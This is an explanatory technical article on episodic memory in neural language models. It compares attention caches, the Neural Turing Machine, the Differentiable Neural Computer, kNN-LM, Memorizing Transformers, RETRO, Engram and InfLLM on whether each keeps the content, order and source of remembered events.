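# Episodic-memory architectures for neural language models

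## What episodic memory is, and where a language model can keep information

Episodic memory is memory of particular events and their context, especially when they happened and where the information came from. Engineers have borrowed the term from psychology for a family of designs that extend language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. An ordinary language model holds information in its weights, the numbers that training sets and that ordinarily stay fixed during use, and in its context window, the text it can attend to directly when it produces its next piece of output. An episodic-memory design adds a separate memory that the system writes and reads while it runs. A related family of designs is meant to allow unlimited context by compressing the past into a state of fixed size, or into weights that keep changing during use.

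Any of these can be called a memory, but whether one is episodic depends on what "episodic" requires.

### Remembering an event and knowing a fact

The psychologist Endel Tulving introduced the distinction between episodic and semantic memory in 1972. Semantic memory is general knowledge that a person holds without a record of learning it. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France could not say when or from whom they learned it. Episodic memory, in Tulving's first formulation, deals with "temporally dated episodes or events" and how they relate to one another in time and place. A memory of yesterday's lunch, for example, includes the table, the company and the conversation, and is distinct from the memory of lunch the day before.

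Brain damage can remove one kind of memory and largely spare the other. *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?* (Davies and Clayton, 2024) describes Clive Wearing, a musician who lost the use of his hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, to a viral infection. Wearing could still play the organ and conduct a choir but forgot events within seconds.

Tulving's definition of episodic memory changed over the years. In *Episodic Memory*, Tulving (2002) described its essence as the combination of the self, subjective time, and "autonoetic" awareness, the special consciousness that accompanies reliving one's own past. In *The history of episodic memory*, Hoerl and McCormack (2024) argue that Tulving held this view all along, but played it down in his early papers because they were written for psychologists who distrusted talk of experience.

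On that definition, it is hard to see how anyone could show that a machine or a bird has episodic memory. Tulving pointed out that two people can give the same correct answer on a memory test although one remembers seeing the item and the other only knows that it was on the list. Experiments on language models score answers, and none of them tests for conscious recollection, so we can set consciousness aside and consider only the part of the concept that shows up in behaviour.

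### What, where and when

Researchers studying animal memory faced this problem first. In 1998 Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays hide wax worms, which the birds prefer but which rot, and peanuts, which keep. The jays searched for the worms when they returned after a short interval, but learned to leave them alone after a longer one. To do this, a bird has to combine information about what it hid, where it hid it and how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like" memory, a term that leaves open whether the birds consciously recall the event.

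Davies and Clayton divide the what-where-when criterion that grew out of this work into three parts. *Content* means that the animal recalls what happened, where and when. *Structure* means that these features form a single representation, so that two events with the same what and where but a different when stay distinct. *Flexibility* means that the animal can use the information in ways the original event did not dictate. For example, a jay that hides worms and later learns how fast they decay will change its search. Davies and Clayton observe that most later studies have tested content and little else.

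Hoerl and McCormack object that knowing what happened, where and when is neither sufficient nor necessary for episodic memory. A historian knows all three about Waterloo without remembering the battle, and people often remember an event vividly but cannot date it. Both points look right. The first is a particular problem when the criterion is applied to computers, because any database row that records an event with its date and place meets it.

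A better way to distinguish episodic memory is by what is lost when the memory of an event fades into knowledge of a fact. Two abilities go first: order memory, which is the ability to say which of two remembered events came first, and source memory, which is the ability to say where a remembered item came from. A fact needs neither, so a memory of an event that has lost both is hard to tell from a fact. Psychologists commonly explain order memory by a slowly drifting temporal context stored with each memory, and source memory by inference from the perceptual and other details recalled with the item.

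*Temporal Context Reinstatement Drives Episodic-Like Order Memory in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) treats the recovery of temporal order as one central aspect of episodic memory and studies it in language models. Basile (2015), in *Rats remind us what actually counts in episodic memory research*, discusses a neat test of source memory by Jonathon Crystal and Alexandra Smith, in which rats foraged in a maze with eight arms. If a rat had found chocolate on its own, more would appear in the same place later, but if the experimenter had set the rat down beside the chocolate, none would. To do well, the rat had to remember how it had come to the chocolate. The rats did this as accurately for two foraging episodes, in identical mazes in different rooms, as for one, and could still tell the episodes apart after a week. Basile concludes that the field does best when it tests features like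 these instead of debating what "counts" as episodic memory.

However, people can also know the order or source of events as a fact. Many people know that Trafalgar came before Waterloo without remembering either battle. A test of order or source is therefore evidence about episodic memory only if the events happened once, while the system was in use, and no training text could have supplied the answer.

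A small case satisfies that condition. Suppose an office uses an assistant that runs on a language model. On Monday Ana tells the assistant that the meeting is in room 12. On Wednesday Ben says that it is in room 30. On Thursday a colleague asks, and the model itself guesses room 45. Three questions follow:

- **Content:** which rooms have come up? Rooms 12, 30 and 45.
- **Order:** which came first? Room 12.
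- **Source:** who named each one? Ana, Ben and the model, in that order.

Someone trying to get to the meeting needs all three answers. A list of rooms alone gives them no way to choose. If they also know the order, they would pick room 45, the latest, which is a guess. If they know both the order and the source, they would pick room 30, the latest room that a person named. The Thursday guess resembles the rats' problem because the system has to separate what it produced from what somebody told it. Psychologists call this reality monitoring.

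### Tokens, weights and attention

Where the assistant could keep Ana's remark depends on how a language model processes text. A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, is a convenient example because *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives its dimensions. It has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and in English a token averages just under four characters. The model turns each token into a vector of 4,096 numbers, passes the vectors through 32 layers of computation, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

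The weights are the roughly eight billion numbers that govern this computation. Training sets them through many small adjustments over an enormous quantity of text, each added to the ones before, so the information they hold resembles semantic memory. A model can often state who signed a treaty and in what year, but this is knowledge about the treaty, not a record of reading the sentence that stated it. Training ended before Monday, so the weights don't contain Ana's remark.

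That leaves the context window. The model's access to it runs through attention, the operation at the heart of the transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, each layer multiplies every token's vector by learned matrices to obtain three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. It helps to think of the key as an address, the value as the content at that address and the query as a search term. With the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the operation is

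$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

For a single query *q* and the keys and values of the tokens up to that point, the calculation has three steps. First, take the dot product of *q* with each key, which is large when the two vectors point the same way, and divide by the square root of the key's length, *d_k*. Second, apply the softmax function, which raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the results are positive and sum to one. Third, add up the values in those proportions:

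$$\text{output}=\sum_i \alpha_i v_i,\qquad \alpha_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i/\sqrt{d_k})}{\sum_j \exp(q\cdot k_j/\sqrt{d_k})}$$

The division matters because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. If the components are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the dot product has variance *d_k*. Without the division, softmax would put nearly all the proportion on one key, leaving almost no gradient for training.

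Suppose a query about Ben's message scores 1 against a key from Ana's message, 2 against one from Ben's and 0 against one from the model's own guess. Softmax turns these scores into proportions of about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09, so the result is a blend that contains mostly Ben's room but also some of Ana's. Real models run many such reads in parallel, each with its own learned matrices (Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of these "heads" in every layer), and later layers can sharpen the results of earlier ones.

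The formula doesn't depend on where a key sits in the text, so shuffling the key-value pairs leaves the sum unchanged. Vaswani and colleagues therefore encoded position separately by adding to each token's vector a pattern of sine and cosine values that differs from position to position. Llama 3.1 uses a later method, rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that grows with position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between them.

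This gives the model limited information about order, because positions count tokens rather than days. If the context window holds the office conversation in its original order, Ana's message comes before Ben's, as it did in time. If a program inserts Ben's message above Ana's, the positions give the wrong order, and only a date in the text can correct it. Similarly, a key-value pair has no separate field for the speaker, so the model has to work out who said what from names in the text or from the markers that open each speaker's turn.

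### The key-value cache and its size

In a transformer that generates text, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Later text therefore cannot change the keys and values of earlier tokens, so the software can compute them once and store them in a key-value cache. The cache saves computation but adds no information. Kfir and Kfir (2026) state in *KV-LTM* that restoring a saved cache and appending a question is mathematically the same as processing the whole text again, provided that the weights, positions and attention masks match and the arithmetic is exact.

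The size of the cache is a matter of multiplication. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), a survey of cache management, gives the general formula: 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × tokens × bytes per number, where the 2 stands for one key and one value. For Llama 3.1 8B, one token costs

$$32 \text{ layers}\times 8 \text{ heads}\times 128 \text{ dimensions}\times 2 \text{ vectors}\times 2 \text{ bytes}=131{,}072 \text{ bytes}$$

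or about 131 kB. A text of 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a novel, needs about 13 GB. The same text as plain characters takes up about 0.4 MB, so the cache is some 33,000 times larger than what it encodes.

The model has 32 query heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values, so four query heads share each set. With 32 sets, the cache would be four times as large. According to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026), the cache for a text of 128,000 tokens takes up 16.8 GB in Llama 3 8B and 41.9 GB in the 70-billion-weight version. It takes up only 8.8 GB in DeepSeek-V2, an even larger model, because that model stores one compressed vector per layer instead of separate keys and values for each head. These designs reduce the memory needed per token, but the cache still grows in proportion to the length of the text.

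The window is also limited in length. *CompKV* (2026) lists the native context length of Llama 3.1 8B as 131,072 tokens. A full window needs a cache of about 17 GB, slightly more than the 16 GB that the model's weights occupy at two bytes each. Once a conversation outgrows the window, some text must be dropped, and the simplest arrangement drops the oldest first. Ana's message would be the first of the three to disappear. When the session closes, the software usually discards the cache.

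Kfir and Kfir propose that personal assistants save every session's cache alongside its text and load it again when a question arrives. For a user who produces 30,000 tokens a day, they estimate that the caches would take up between 0.34 and 3.6 TB a year, depending on the model, compared with about 49 MB for the text alone. Llama 3.1 8B, at 131 kB per token, would need about 1.4 TB. Their paper works out the design and its storage requirements but leaves the quality of the answers to be measured later. These storage requirements explain why most designers look for something smaller to keep than the full cache.

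### External stores and the three axes

The usual alternative is an external store, a memory that is separate from the weights and the context window, has its own rules for writing and reading, and is defined by four operations.

- **Write** adds or changes an entry. The entry may be a verbatim sentence, a summary, an extracted fact or a vector.
- **Address** picks out the entries that bear on the current computation, by a key, by similarity to the question, by date or by some learned rule.
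- **Read** brings those entries into the computation, either as text in the context window or as vectors that the network mixes into its own.
- **Forget** removes entries, or lets new ones overwrite them.

Each operation can lose the order or source of information while keeping the content. A write that shortens Ana's message to "meeting in room 12" loses who sent it. Addressing by similarity rates all three messages as close matches because they are about the same thing, regardless of which came last. A read that lists entries from best match to worst puts them in the window in an order unrelated to time. Forgetting the oldest entries first removes Monday's message. Kfir and Kfir make a related division for assistants in general, in which evidence can become unreachable because the system stores something other than the original, does not retain the original, or selects only part of what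 it has stored for a given question.

Attention fits this scheme only loosely. The cache gains an entry with every token, whether or not the token is worth keeping, and the forward computation determines how each read is done. *Memory for Large Language Models*, a July 2026 survey by Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, uses this as the first of three axes for classifying memory designs.

The first axis is representation. *Implicit* memory is a by-product of the model's computation, with no separate interface for storing or retrieving information. *Explicit* memory is a separate component with its own rules for access and updates. The key-value cache counts as implicit, even though it is stored as a concrete block of numbers, because nothing can address or edit it independently of the forward computation. The second axis is the timing of updates. *Offline* memory changes only during training or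 another preparatory phase, while *online* memory also changes during use. The third axis is persistence, *short-term* or *long-term*, by which Zhoubian and colleagues mean how far back stored information can still affect the computation.

| Where the information sits | Representation | Updates | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key-value cache of a transformer | implicit | online | short-term |
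| Fixed-size state of a recurrent model such as Mamba | implicit | online | long-term |
| Searchable table of past contexts and the tokens that followed them (kNN-LM) | explicit | offline | long-term |
| Memory module whose weights change during use (Titans) | explicit | online | long-term |
| Weights fixed by training | outside the survey | | |
| Text database that a separate program searches | outside the survey | | |

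The last two rows reflect a choice of scope by Zhoubian and colleagues, who cover only memory that belongs to the model's architecture or its dynamics during use. They leave out ordinary trained weights and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program searches a database for passages similar to the question and places them in the context window. That scope is reasonable for a survey of architectures, but it excludes many of the systems that people use as memory for assistants.

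On the persistence axis, the fixed-size state of a recurrent model counts as long-term because it can carry compressed traces of a very long text, but it may still be lost when the session ends. How much text a memory spans is separate from whether it lasts between sessions, and an assistant that has to recall Monday's message on Friday needs a memory that does both.

More important, none of the axes covers order or source. Zhoubian and colleagues state that the division into factual and episodic memory is about function, and is separate from their question of how an architecture represents information. A design can therefore rate best on all three axes and still fail two of the three meeting-room questions. For example, a store might keep an unordered set of the room numbers mentioned, without dates or names. This store is explicit, online and long-term, but on Friday it holds 12, 30 and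 45 with no record of which came first or who named any of them.

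## Stores that the network addresses by key or by content

Writing only the numbers 12, 30 and 45 to a store loses the order and source of the messages. In 2014 and 2016, researchers at Google DeepMind trained networks to choose what to write into a table of vectors, where to put it and how to find it again. The 2016 design also recorded the order of its writes. Later designers of language models mostly gave up on learned writing, and instead stored everything and focused on search.

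### The Neural Turing Machine

Graves, Wayne and Danihelka (2014), in *Neural Turing Machines*, connected a neural network, the controller, to a matrix *M* whose rows are memory slots. At each step the controller takes in one piece of input and outputs instructions for reading and writing.

An ordinary computer reads one address at a time. Gradient training has trouble learning such a choice, because a jump from slot 4 to slot 5 does not vary smoothly with the network's weights. Graves and colleagues therefore made every operation soft. A read spreads weights *w(i)* over all the slots, with the weights summing to one, and returns the blend Σ *w(i)M(i)*. This is the same arithmetic as attention. A write uses an erase vector *e*, whose components lie between 0 and 1, and an add vector *a*:

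$$M_t(i)=M_{t-1}(i)\,[1-w_t(i)\,e_t]+w_t(i)\,a_t$$

Suppose one number in a slot is 0.8, and the controller puts a weight of 0.9 on that slot, with a full erase and an add value of 0.3. The new number is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.35, which includes a tenth of the old value. This design forgets by gradually overwriting old values.

The weights come from two addressing methods. In content addressing, the controller outputs a key *k* and a strength β, and each slot receives weight according to how well it matches the key:

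$$w(i)=\frac{\exp(\beta\cos(k,M(i)))}{\sum_j\exp(\beta\cos(k,M(j)))}$$

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. If three slots score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.2, a strength of 1 gives weights of about 0.42, 0.38 and 0.21, which is close to a plain average. A strength of 20 gives about 0.88, 0.12 and 0. Unlike in a transformer, a slot has no separate key, so the controller matches against the stored content itself.

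Location addressing does not use content. The controller takes the weights from its previous step and rotates them, for example by one slot, then sharpens them so that repeated shifts do not spread them over many slots. The design preserves order only through this shift. If each write goes one slot after the last, the slot numbers follow the order of the events.

Graves and colleagues tested this with a copying task. In training, the network received up to 20 random strings of eight bits and had to reproduce them in sequence. With 128 slots it learned much faster than an LSTM, the standard recurrent network at the time, which carries a fixed-size vector from step to step and has no external store. The LSTM degraded rapidly beyond 20 strings, whereas the network with slots copied sequences of 30 and 50 with very few mistakes. At length 120, the network with slots got nearly all the content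 right but duplicated one string, which pushed every later string back one place.

Another task was closer to order memory. The network saw a list of items, then one of them again, and had to return the item that had followed it in the list. After training on lists of two to six items, one version was nearly perfect on lists of up to 12. Researchers who inspected a network doing the task found that it located the queried item by content and then moved one position forward.

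All of this depends on writes going to neighbouring slots. Graves, Wayne and colleagues (2016), in *Hybrid computing using a neural network with dynamic external memory*, point out that once the write head jumps elsewhere, the read head cannot recover the order of the writes before and after the jump. In the meeting-room example, the memory would hold all three rooms, and it would hold their order if the controller had happened to use consecutive slots. A slot has no field for a speaker, so the memory would hold the names only if the controller had learned in training to write a name into the vector along with the room.

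### Temporal links in the Differentiable Neural Computer

The 2016 Differentiable Neural Computer (DNC) keeps the soft reads, erase-and-add writes and content lookup, but drops the shift. A usage vector tracks which slots are occupied, so the controller can write to any free slot and release slots it no longer needs. A temporal link matrix *L*, with one row and one column per slot, records the order of writes. The entry *L[i, j]* is close to 1 if the write to slot *i* came right after the write to slot *j*.

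To maintain the matrix, the DNC also keeps a precedence vector *p*, which marks the slot of the latest write. With *w* now standing for the write weights, the two updates are

$$L_t[i,j]=(1-w_t[i]-w_t[j])\,L_{t-1}[i,j]+w_t[i]\,p_{t-1}[j],\qquad L_t[i,i]=0$$

$$p_t=\Bigl(1-\sum_i w_t[i]\Bigr)p_{t-1}+w_t$$

The first term of the link update removes old links into and out of any slot being written. The second adds a link from the previously written slot to the current one. The diagonal stays at zero because following a link from a slot to itself makes no sense.

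Suppose the controller writes Ana's message to slot 2, Ben's to slot 3 and the model's guess to slot 1, each time with its full weight on one slot. *L* and *p* start at zero.

1. **Ana, slot 2.** The write weights are (0, 1, 0). Since *p* is still zero, no link forms. Afterwards *p* = (0, 1, 0).
2. **Ben, slot 3.** The write weights are (0, 0, 1). The second term gives *L*[3, 2] = 1 × 1 = 1, and *p* becomes (0, 0, 1).
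3. **The guess, slot 1.** The write weights are (1, 0, 0), so *L*[1, 3] = 1. The link from slot 2 to slot 3 survives, because this write touches neither of them: (1 − 0 − 0) × 1 = 1.

The result is

$$L_3=\begin{pmatrix}0&0&1\\0&0&0\\0&1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The network computes *Lw* to step forwards from a set of read weights *w*, and uses the transpose, *Lᵀw*, to step backwards. Starting at Ana's slot, with *w* = (0, 1, 0), *Lw* is (0, 0, 1), which is Ben's slot. Another step gives (1, 0, 0), the model's guess, and one more gives all zeros, which marks the end of the chain. Stepping backwards from the guess leads to Ben and then to Ana. At each read, the controller sets the mix of a step back, a step forward and a content lookup. It can find any message about the room by content, then step back to the start of the chain, room 12.

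So the DNC's design keeps the information needed to answer the order question, whatever the controller has learned to write. However, the links record the order of writes but not their times, so the gap between Monday and Wednesday looks the same as a gap of one second. Overwriting also breaks the chain. If Ben sends a correction and the controller overwrites slot 3, the update deletes the links on both sides of that slot and adds a new one from slot 1 to slot 3. Ana's message is still in slot 2, but nothing connects it to the others any more. The DNC's update rule has no step for joining the neighbours of an overwritten slot, as one would when removing an entry from a linked list.

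Graves and colleagues found direct evidence that the links matter. They trained networks to copy sequences of up to 100 random vectors, using a controller that could not hold the sequence in its own state. They made 20 runs with the full link matrix, 20 with a sparse version and 20 with the matrix switched off. Networks with either version of the matrix showed abrupt drops in error when they learned a copying procedure that worked for longer sequences. The researchers concluded that the task "cannot easily be solved" without the matrix.

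A DNC answered questions about short synthetic stories with a mean error of 3.8%, against 7.5% for the best earlier system trained on all 20 question types together. It also learned to follow routes through randomly generated graphs, with 98.8% accuracy on the hardest lesson, while the best LSTM reached 37% on the easiest. In a test on part of the London Underground map, one read head followed the temporal links to fetch the route instructions in order while another found the stations by content.

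These were small, artificial problems, with at most 512 slots. The full link matrix grows with the square of the number of slots, so 512 slots need 262,144 entries, but Graves and colleagues found that keeping about eight links per slot worked as well. The links also degrade with time, and *Improving Differentiable Neural Computers* (2019) reports that the forward and backward steps become noisier for slots that stay in memory for long. The update rule causes this. If every later write leaves a stray weight of 0.01 on each of two old slots, the link between them shrinks by 2% per write and falls to about 0.13 after 100 writes. Each old slot also picks up weak false links to whatever the controller wrote last. The 2019 paper adds a step that sharpens the result of following a link, which reduces the harm but leaves the noise in the matrix.

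### kNN-LM: a datastore of contexts and next tokens

Training a controller to manage a memory is difficult. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) avoids this problem by storing everything without any further training. Its method, kNN-LM (*k* nearest neighbours language model), starts from an already trained language model with 247 million weights.

To build the datastore, the model processes a body of text once. At every token, the software saves a key, which is the vector of 1,024 numbers that the last layer computed from the preceding context, and a value, which is the token that came next. The training text of WikiText-103, a benchmark made from Wikipedia articles, gives 103 million of these pairs.

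In use, the model computes the same kind of vector *q* for its current context and the software finds the 1,024 nearest keys. Each neighbour then counts towards its own next token, by an amount that falls with its squared distance *d* from *q*:

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y)\propto\sum_{(k_i,v_i)\in\mathcal N}\mathbb 1[v_i=y]\,\exp(-d(k_i,q))$$

The final prediction interpolates between this and the language model's own:

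$$p(y)=\lambda\,p_{\text{kNN}}(y)+(1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

The best value of λ on WikiText-103 was 0.25. Suppose the datastore held the three meeting-room messages and the current context ended "the meeting is in room". If the entries for rooms 12, 30 and 45 lie at distances 2, 1 and 3, their shares are about 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. If the model alone gave "30" a probability of 0.01, the combined probability would be 0.25 × 0.67 + 0.75 × 0.01, or about 0.17.

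Perplexity, the usual measure in this work, is the exponential of the average negative log probability a model assigns to the correct next token. A perplexity of 16 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 16 equally likely tokens. On WikiText-103, the datastore lowered perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, a record at the time. A larger experiment compared storing text with training on it. A model trained on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia scored 19.59, and one trained on about three billion scored 15.17. The model trained on 100 million tokens scored 13.73 when it had a datastore of the three billion.

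Khandelwal and colleagues also tested whether weights could replace the datastore. They trained a model until it predicted every token of its training text perfectly, then blended its predictions with the original model's. This improved perplexity by only 0.1, compared with 1.9 for the datastore. The result is good evidence that a separate store can beat ordinary weights at reusing text, though the test involved predicting Wikipedia articles, not recalling events.

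Most of the gain came from stored training text rather than recent experience. The researchers also tried a "continuous cache", an older technique that is much closer to episodic memory because it stores vectors from earlier in the document the model is processing. On its own, the cache lowered perplexity only from 18.65 to 18.27. They suggest the improvement was small because the model could already copy recent words through attention, over a context of up to 3,072 tokens.

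An engineer could add the office conversation to the datastore, which would let the model answer the question about content but not those about order and source. An entry has no date or speaker, and the formula adds together the neighbours that share a next token, so ten mentions of room 12 by ten different people become a single number. The stored vector may reflect who was speaking, because it summarises the preceding text, but the formula uses it only to measure distance.

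### Memorizing Transformers: a longer cache at one layer

Wu, Rabe and colleagues (2022), in *Memorizing Transformers*, moved the search inside the network and applied it to the current text. Their 12-layer model processes a long document in pieces, which are 512 tokens long in the basic version. After each piece, the ninth layer appends its keys and values to an external memory, which drops the oldest pairs when it is full. Because only one layer stores anything, the memory takes a twelfth of the space of a full key-value cache of the same length.

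To read, each attention head searches the memory with the same query that it uses for ordinary attention. An approximate search returns the 32 closest keys (it finds about 90% of the true ones), and the head applies softmax to those and sums their values. A learned gate then mixes the result *V_m* with the result *V_c* of attention over the local text:

$$V=g\,V_m+(1-g)\,V_c,\qquad g=\sigma(b)$$

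Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and *b* is one learned number per head. A head with *b* = 2 takes 88% of its output from memory. The gate is the same for every token, so a head cannot rely on memory more for names than for commas. Even so, most heads learned to use the external memory almost exclusively.

The researchers measured perplexity on five kinds of long text. The strongest baseline had a local context of 2,048 tokens plus a cache of the previous 2,048. Adding a memory of 65,000 tokens lowered perplexity from 2.10 to 1.80 on computer code, from 2.42 to 2.26 on mathematics papers and from 11.88 to 11.37 on books. Perplexity on the mathematics papers kept improving as the memory grew to 262,000 tokens. In a separate comparison, adding a memory of 8,000 tokens had the same effect as making the model five times larger.

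The memory helped most with rare words that first appeared much earlier in the text, such as proper names, citations and function names. The researchers checked ten cases in formal mathematical proofs where the model had to predict a lemma's name, and in eight the search had found the body of that lemma. The model was recalling specific text it had seen once, which is closer to episodic memory than anything in the main kNN-LM experiments. However, the longest local context tested was 2,048 tokens, so the results don't establish whether the memory beats a context window as long as the memory.

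Wu and colleagues use a position bias, a learned adjustment that depends on how far apart two tokens are, for attention over the local text but not over retrieved memories, so the retrieved entries do not carry their position. They cite earlier experiments on books in which relative position did not appear to matter at long range, and they note that their bias would treat all distant tokens alike anyway.

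That justification is sound for predicting the next word of a novel, because a character's name is the same whether it last appeared 5,000 or 50,000 tokens ago. It is much weaker for a question about which of two statements came later, and perplexity on books and code is unlikely to reveal this weakness. The store contains the order of its entries, since the software must track which pairs are oldest so that it can drop them, but the read does not use it. Ana's and Ben's entries therefore enter the softmax as two matching keys, and the sum would be the same if Ben had spoken first.

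The memory can answer the content question as long as the entries survive. It has no separate field for the source, so the model's own guess of room 45 would be stored as the same kind of keys and values as the messages from Ana and Ben. A stored value might still indicate who wrote a message if the text includes names and the earlier layers have mixed a name into that value. Wu and colleagues also clear the memory at the start of each new document, so Monday's message would be available on Friday only if the week's conversation counted as one document.

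Vectors are also a problem for long-term memory because stored keys match new queries only if the same weights produced both. Wu and colleagues encountered this during training, when the weights changed and the old keys in memory became "stale". An assistant that stored its memory as activations rather than plain text would face the same problem whenever its makers updated the model.

### External stores that are not episodic

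A store can be external without being episodic, if it records no particular experience.

*Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, a DeepMind model that retrieves text by key. Its database of web pages, books, news, Wikipedia and code held 1.75 trillion tokens at evaluation, divided into chunks of 64. Each key is a vector summary of a chunk, produced by BERT, an older language model whose weights stay frozen. Each value is the text of that chunk and the 64 tokens that followed it. As RETRO generates text, it searches the database once per chunk. A small encoder network processes the retrieved passages, and the main network attends to the encoder's output. Each search takes about 10 milliseconds, and searching once per 64 tokens takes much less computation than kNN-LM's search at every token. RETRO performed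 comparably to GPT-3 on a standard collection of test texts with 25 times fewer weights.

RETRO's database holds text that other people wrote before the system ran. During training, Borgeaud and colleagues also had to keep the model's current document out of its search results, because the search could otherwise return the next chunk, the text the model was learning to predict. RETRO therefore learned to use other documents and had no practice in consulting its own past. Ana's message is not in the database, but an engineer could index the office conversation. Since RETRO's values are text, a speaker's name would survive if it fell within the chunk. The transcript would then supply the source, and the architecture would add nothing to it.

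Engram, from the Chinese company DeepSeek and Peking University, is further still from episodic memory, although neuroscientists use the word "engram" for the physical trace that an experience leaves in the brain. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, start from the observation that language models spend several early layers working out familiar phrases and names, which a table could simply supply. Their module works as follows:

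1. It takes the last few tokens of the text and ignores differences such as capitalisation.
2. It passes each short sequence through several hash functions, fixed formulas that turn the tokens into row numbers in a large table of vectors. Using several functions limits the damage when two phrases land on the same row.
3. It joins the vectors from those rows and compares them with the network's current state. The result is a gate between 0 and 1, which shrinks the contribution when the looked-up phrase does not suit the context.
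4. It adds the gated result to the network's computation.

Training sets the table's vectors, which do not change during use. In a comparison of models with 27 billion weights and equal computation per token, the one with an Engram table scored 3.4 points higher on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 5.0 points higher on BBH, a set of reasoning problems. It also scored 97.0 on a test of finding several items in a long text, against 84.2 for the comparison model. The table stores none of that text, so a better score on recall from context does not show that the context is stored in the new memory. Cheng and colleagues attribute the gain to attention, which has more capacity for distant material once a lookup handles the familiar phrases.

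In the office example, the words "in room 12" produce the same row numbers regardless of the day or whether Ana, Ben or the model wrote them. The table's values were fixed before any of them spoke. A model with Engram could still answer all three questions from its context window, but the table would contribute only what it had learned about such phrases.

The table below shows what each design keeps by construction. "No" means the design doesn't guarantee this, though a trained network might sometimes do it.

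| Design | When the store changes | Which rooms? | Which came first? | Who named each? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Turing Machine | during use | yes, until overwritten | only while writes fall in neighbouring slots | no |
| Differentiable Neural Computer | during use | yes, until overwritten | yes, until an overwrite breaks the chain | no |
| kNN-LM | when an engineer builds the datastore | only if it includes the conversation | no | no |
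| Memorizing Transformers | during use, emptied between documents | yes, until the entry drops out | no | no |
| RETRO | when an engineer builds the database | only if it includes the conversation | no | no |
| Engram | during training | no | no | no |

The second column matters most for whether a store can be episodic, and it depends on policy as much as on mechanism. kNN-LM stores general knowledge when its datastore contains Wikipedia, but the same code would record experience if it were fed each conversation as it happened, though poorly without dates or speakers.

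### The line in 2025 and 2026

*Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (2025) examines how kNN-LM handles rare tokens, where Khandelwal and colleagues had found it most helpful. The paper also notes that, under the interpolation formula, the store improves the prediction of a token only when it gives that token a higher probability than the language model does.

Memorizing Transformers lost much of its advantage as context windows grew. In 2022 its memory of 262,000 tokens was 128 times as long as its longest local context. Llama 3.1 8B attends directly to 131,072 tokens, in every layer and with their positions. Searching a long cache for the best-matching parts still saves computation. MoBA, a 2025 design listed by Zhoubian and colleagues, uses content to choose which blocks of the cache to attend to, and EM-LLM groups the cache into events before searching it. Zhoubian and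 colleagues label only kNN-LM retrieval-augmented among the explicit memories in their survey. More than half of the explicit designs from 2025 and 2026 change a memory inside the model during use, often by adjusting weights.

The DNC has returned mainly as a way to think about transformers. *Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (Tang and Xie, 2026) argues that a transformer layer is exactly a DNC whose controller keeps no state between steps, whose memory is written once per token and never erased, and whose reads use content alone. "Exactly" is too strong, because the proof matches each token's key against the stored values, whereas a real transformer matches a query against separate stored keys. The comparison holds if the memory stores keys and values side by side, and it helps show which parts of the DNC transformers lack, including the temporal links.

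Tang and Xie suggest restoring such links to give attention a record of sequence beyond its position encodings. The links would take little storage. At eight per entry, a memory of 262,144 tokens would need about two million links, while a Memorizing Transformer of that size already stores half a billion numbers in its keys and values. Training might be more difficult. The DNC learned to follow its links on synthetic tasks with at most 512 slots, and Tang and Xie offer a derivation but no experiment, so it is unclear whether a large language model would learn to use the links.

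## Stores divided into events or passages

The Memorizing Transformer stores every token separately, so a search can return the "30" in Ben's message without Ben's name or the words that show what the number refers to. Searching is also slow because each attention head needs its own entry for every token.

Other designers store runs of consecutive tokens or compress a whole passage into one vector. They then have to choose where to divide the text. The simplest rule is to cut after a fixed number of tokens, but this ignores the content, so some cuts fall in the middle of a message.

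### Fixed blocks in InfLLM

*InfLLM* (Xiao, Zhang et al., 2024) adds a memory to existing language models without further training. The model attends as usual to roughly its most recent 4,000 tokens. The system stores the keys and values of older tokens in fixed blocks of 128 tokens and searches these blocks for material relevant to the current text.

To avoid comparing each query with all 128 keys in a block, the software picks four tokens to represent it. It scores token *m* by how strongly later tokens attended to it:

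$$r_m=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{j=1}^{l} q_{m+j}\cdot k_m$$

Here *k_m* is the token's key, *q_{m+j}* is the query of the token *j* places later, and *l* is the length of the local window. The four highest-scoring tokens in each block represent it. The software sums the dot products between the current queries and those four keys, then loads the best-matching blocks whole. For Llama 3 8B, it loads 32 blocks, or 4,096 tokens.

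These blocks come from scattered places in the text, and a model trained on short texts has not been trained on distances as long as 100,000 tokens. Xiao and colleagues therefore give every retrieved token the same distance from the current one, equal to the length of the local window. This keeps the distances within the range used in training, but it removes any positional difference between earlier and later blocks.

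On ∞-Bench, a set of tasks on texts that average 145,000 tokens, Llama 3 8B scored 18.4 alone and 45.0 with InfLLM. Most of the gain came on tasks that required finding passkeys and numbers hidden in irrelevant text, where scores rose from below 10 to 99 or 100. Scores for summaries and multiple-choice questions barely changed.

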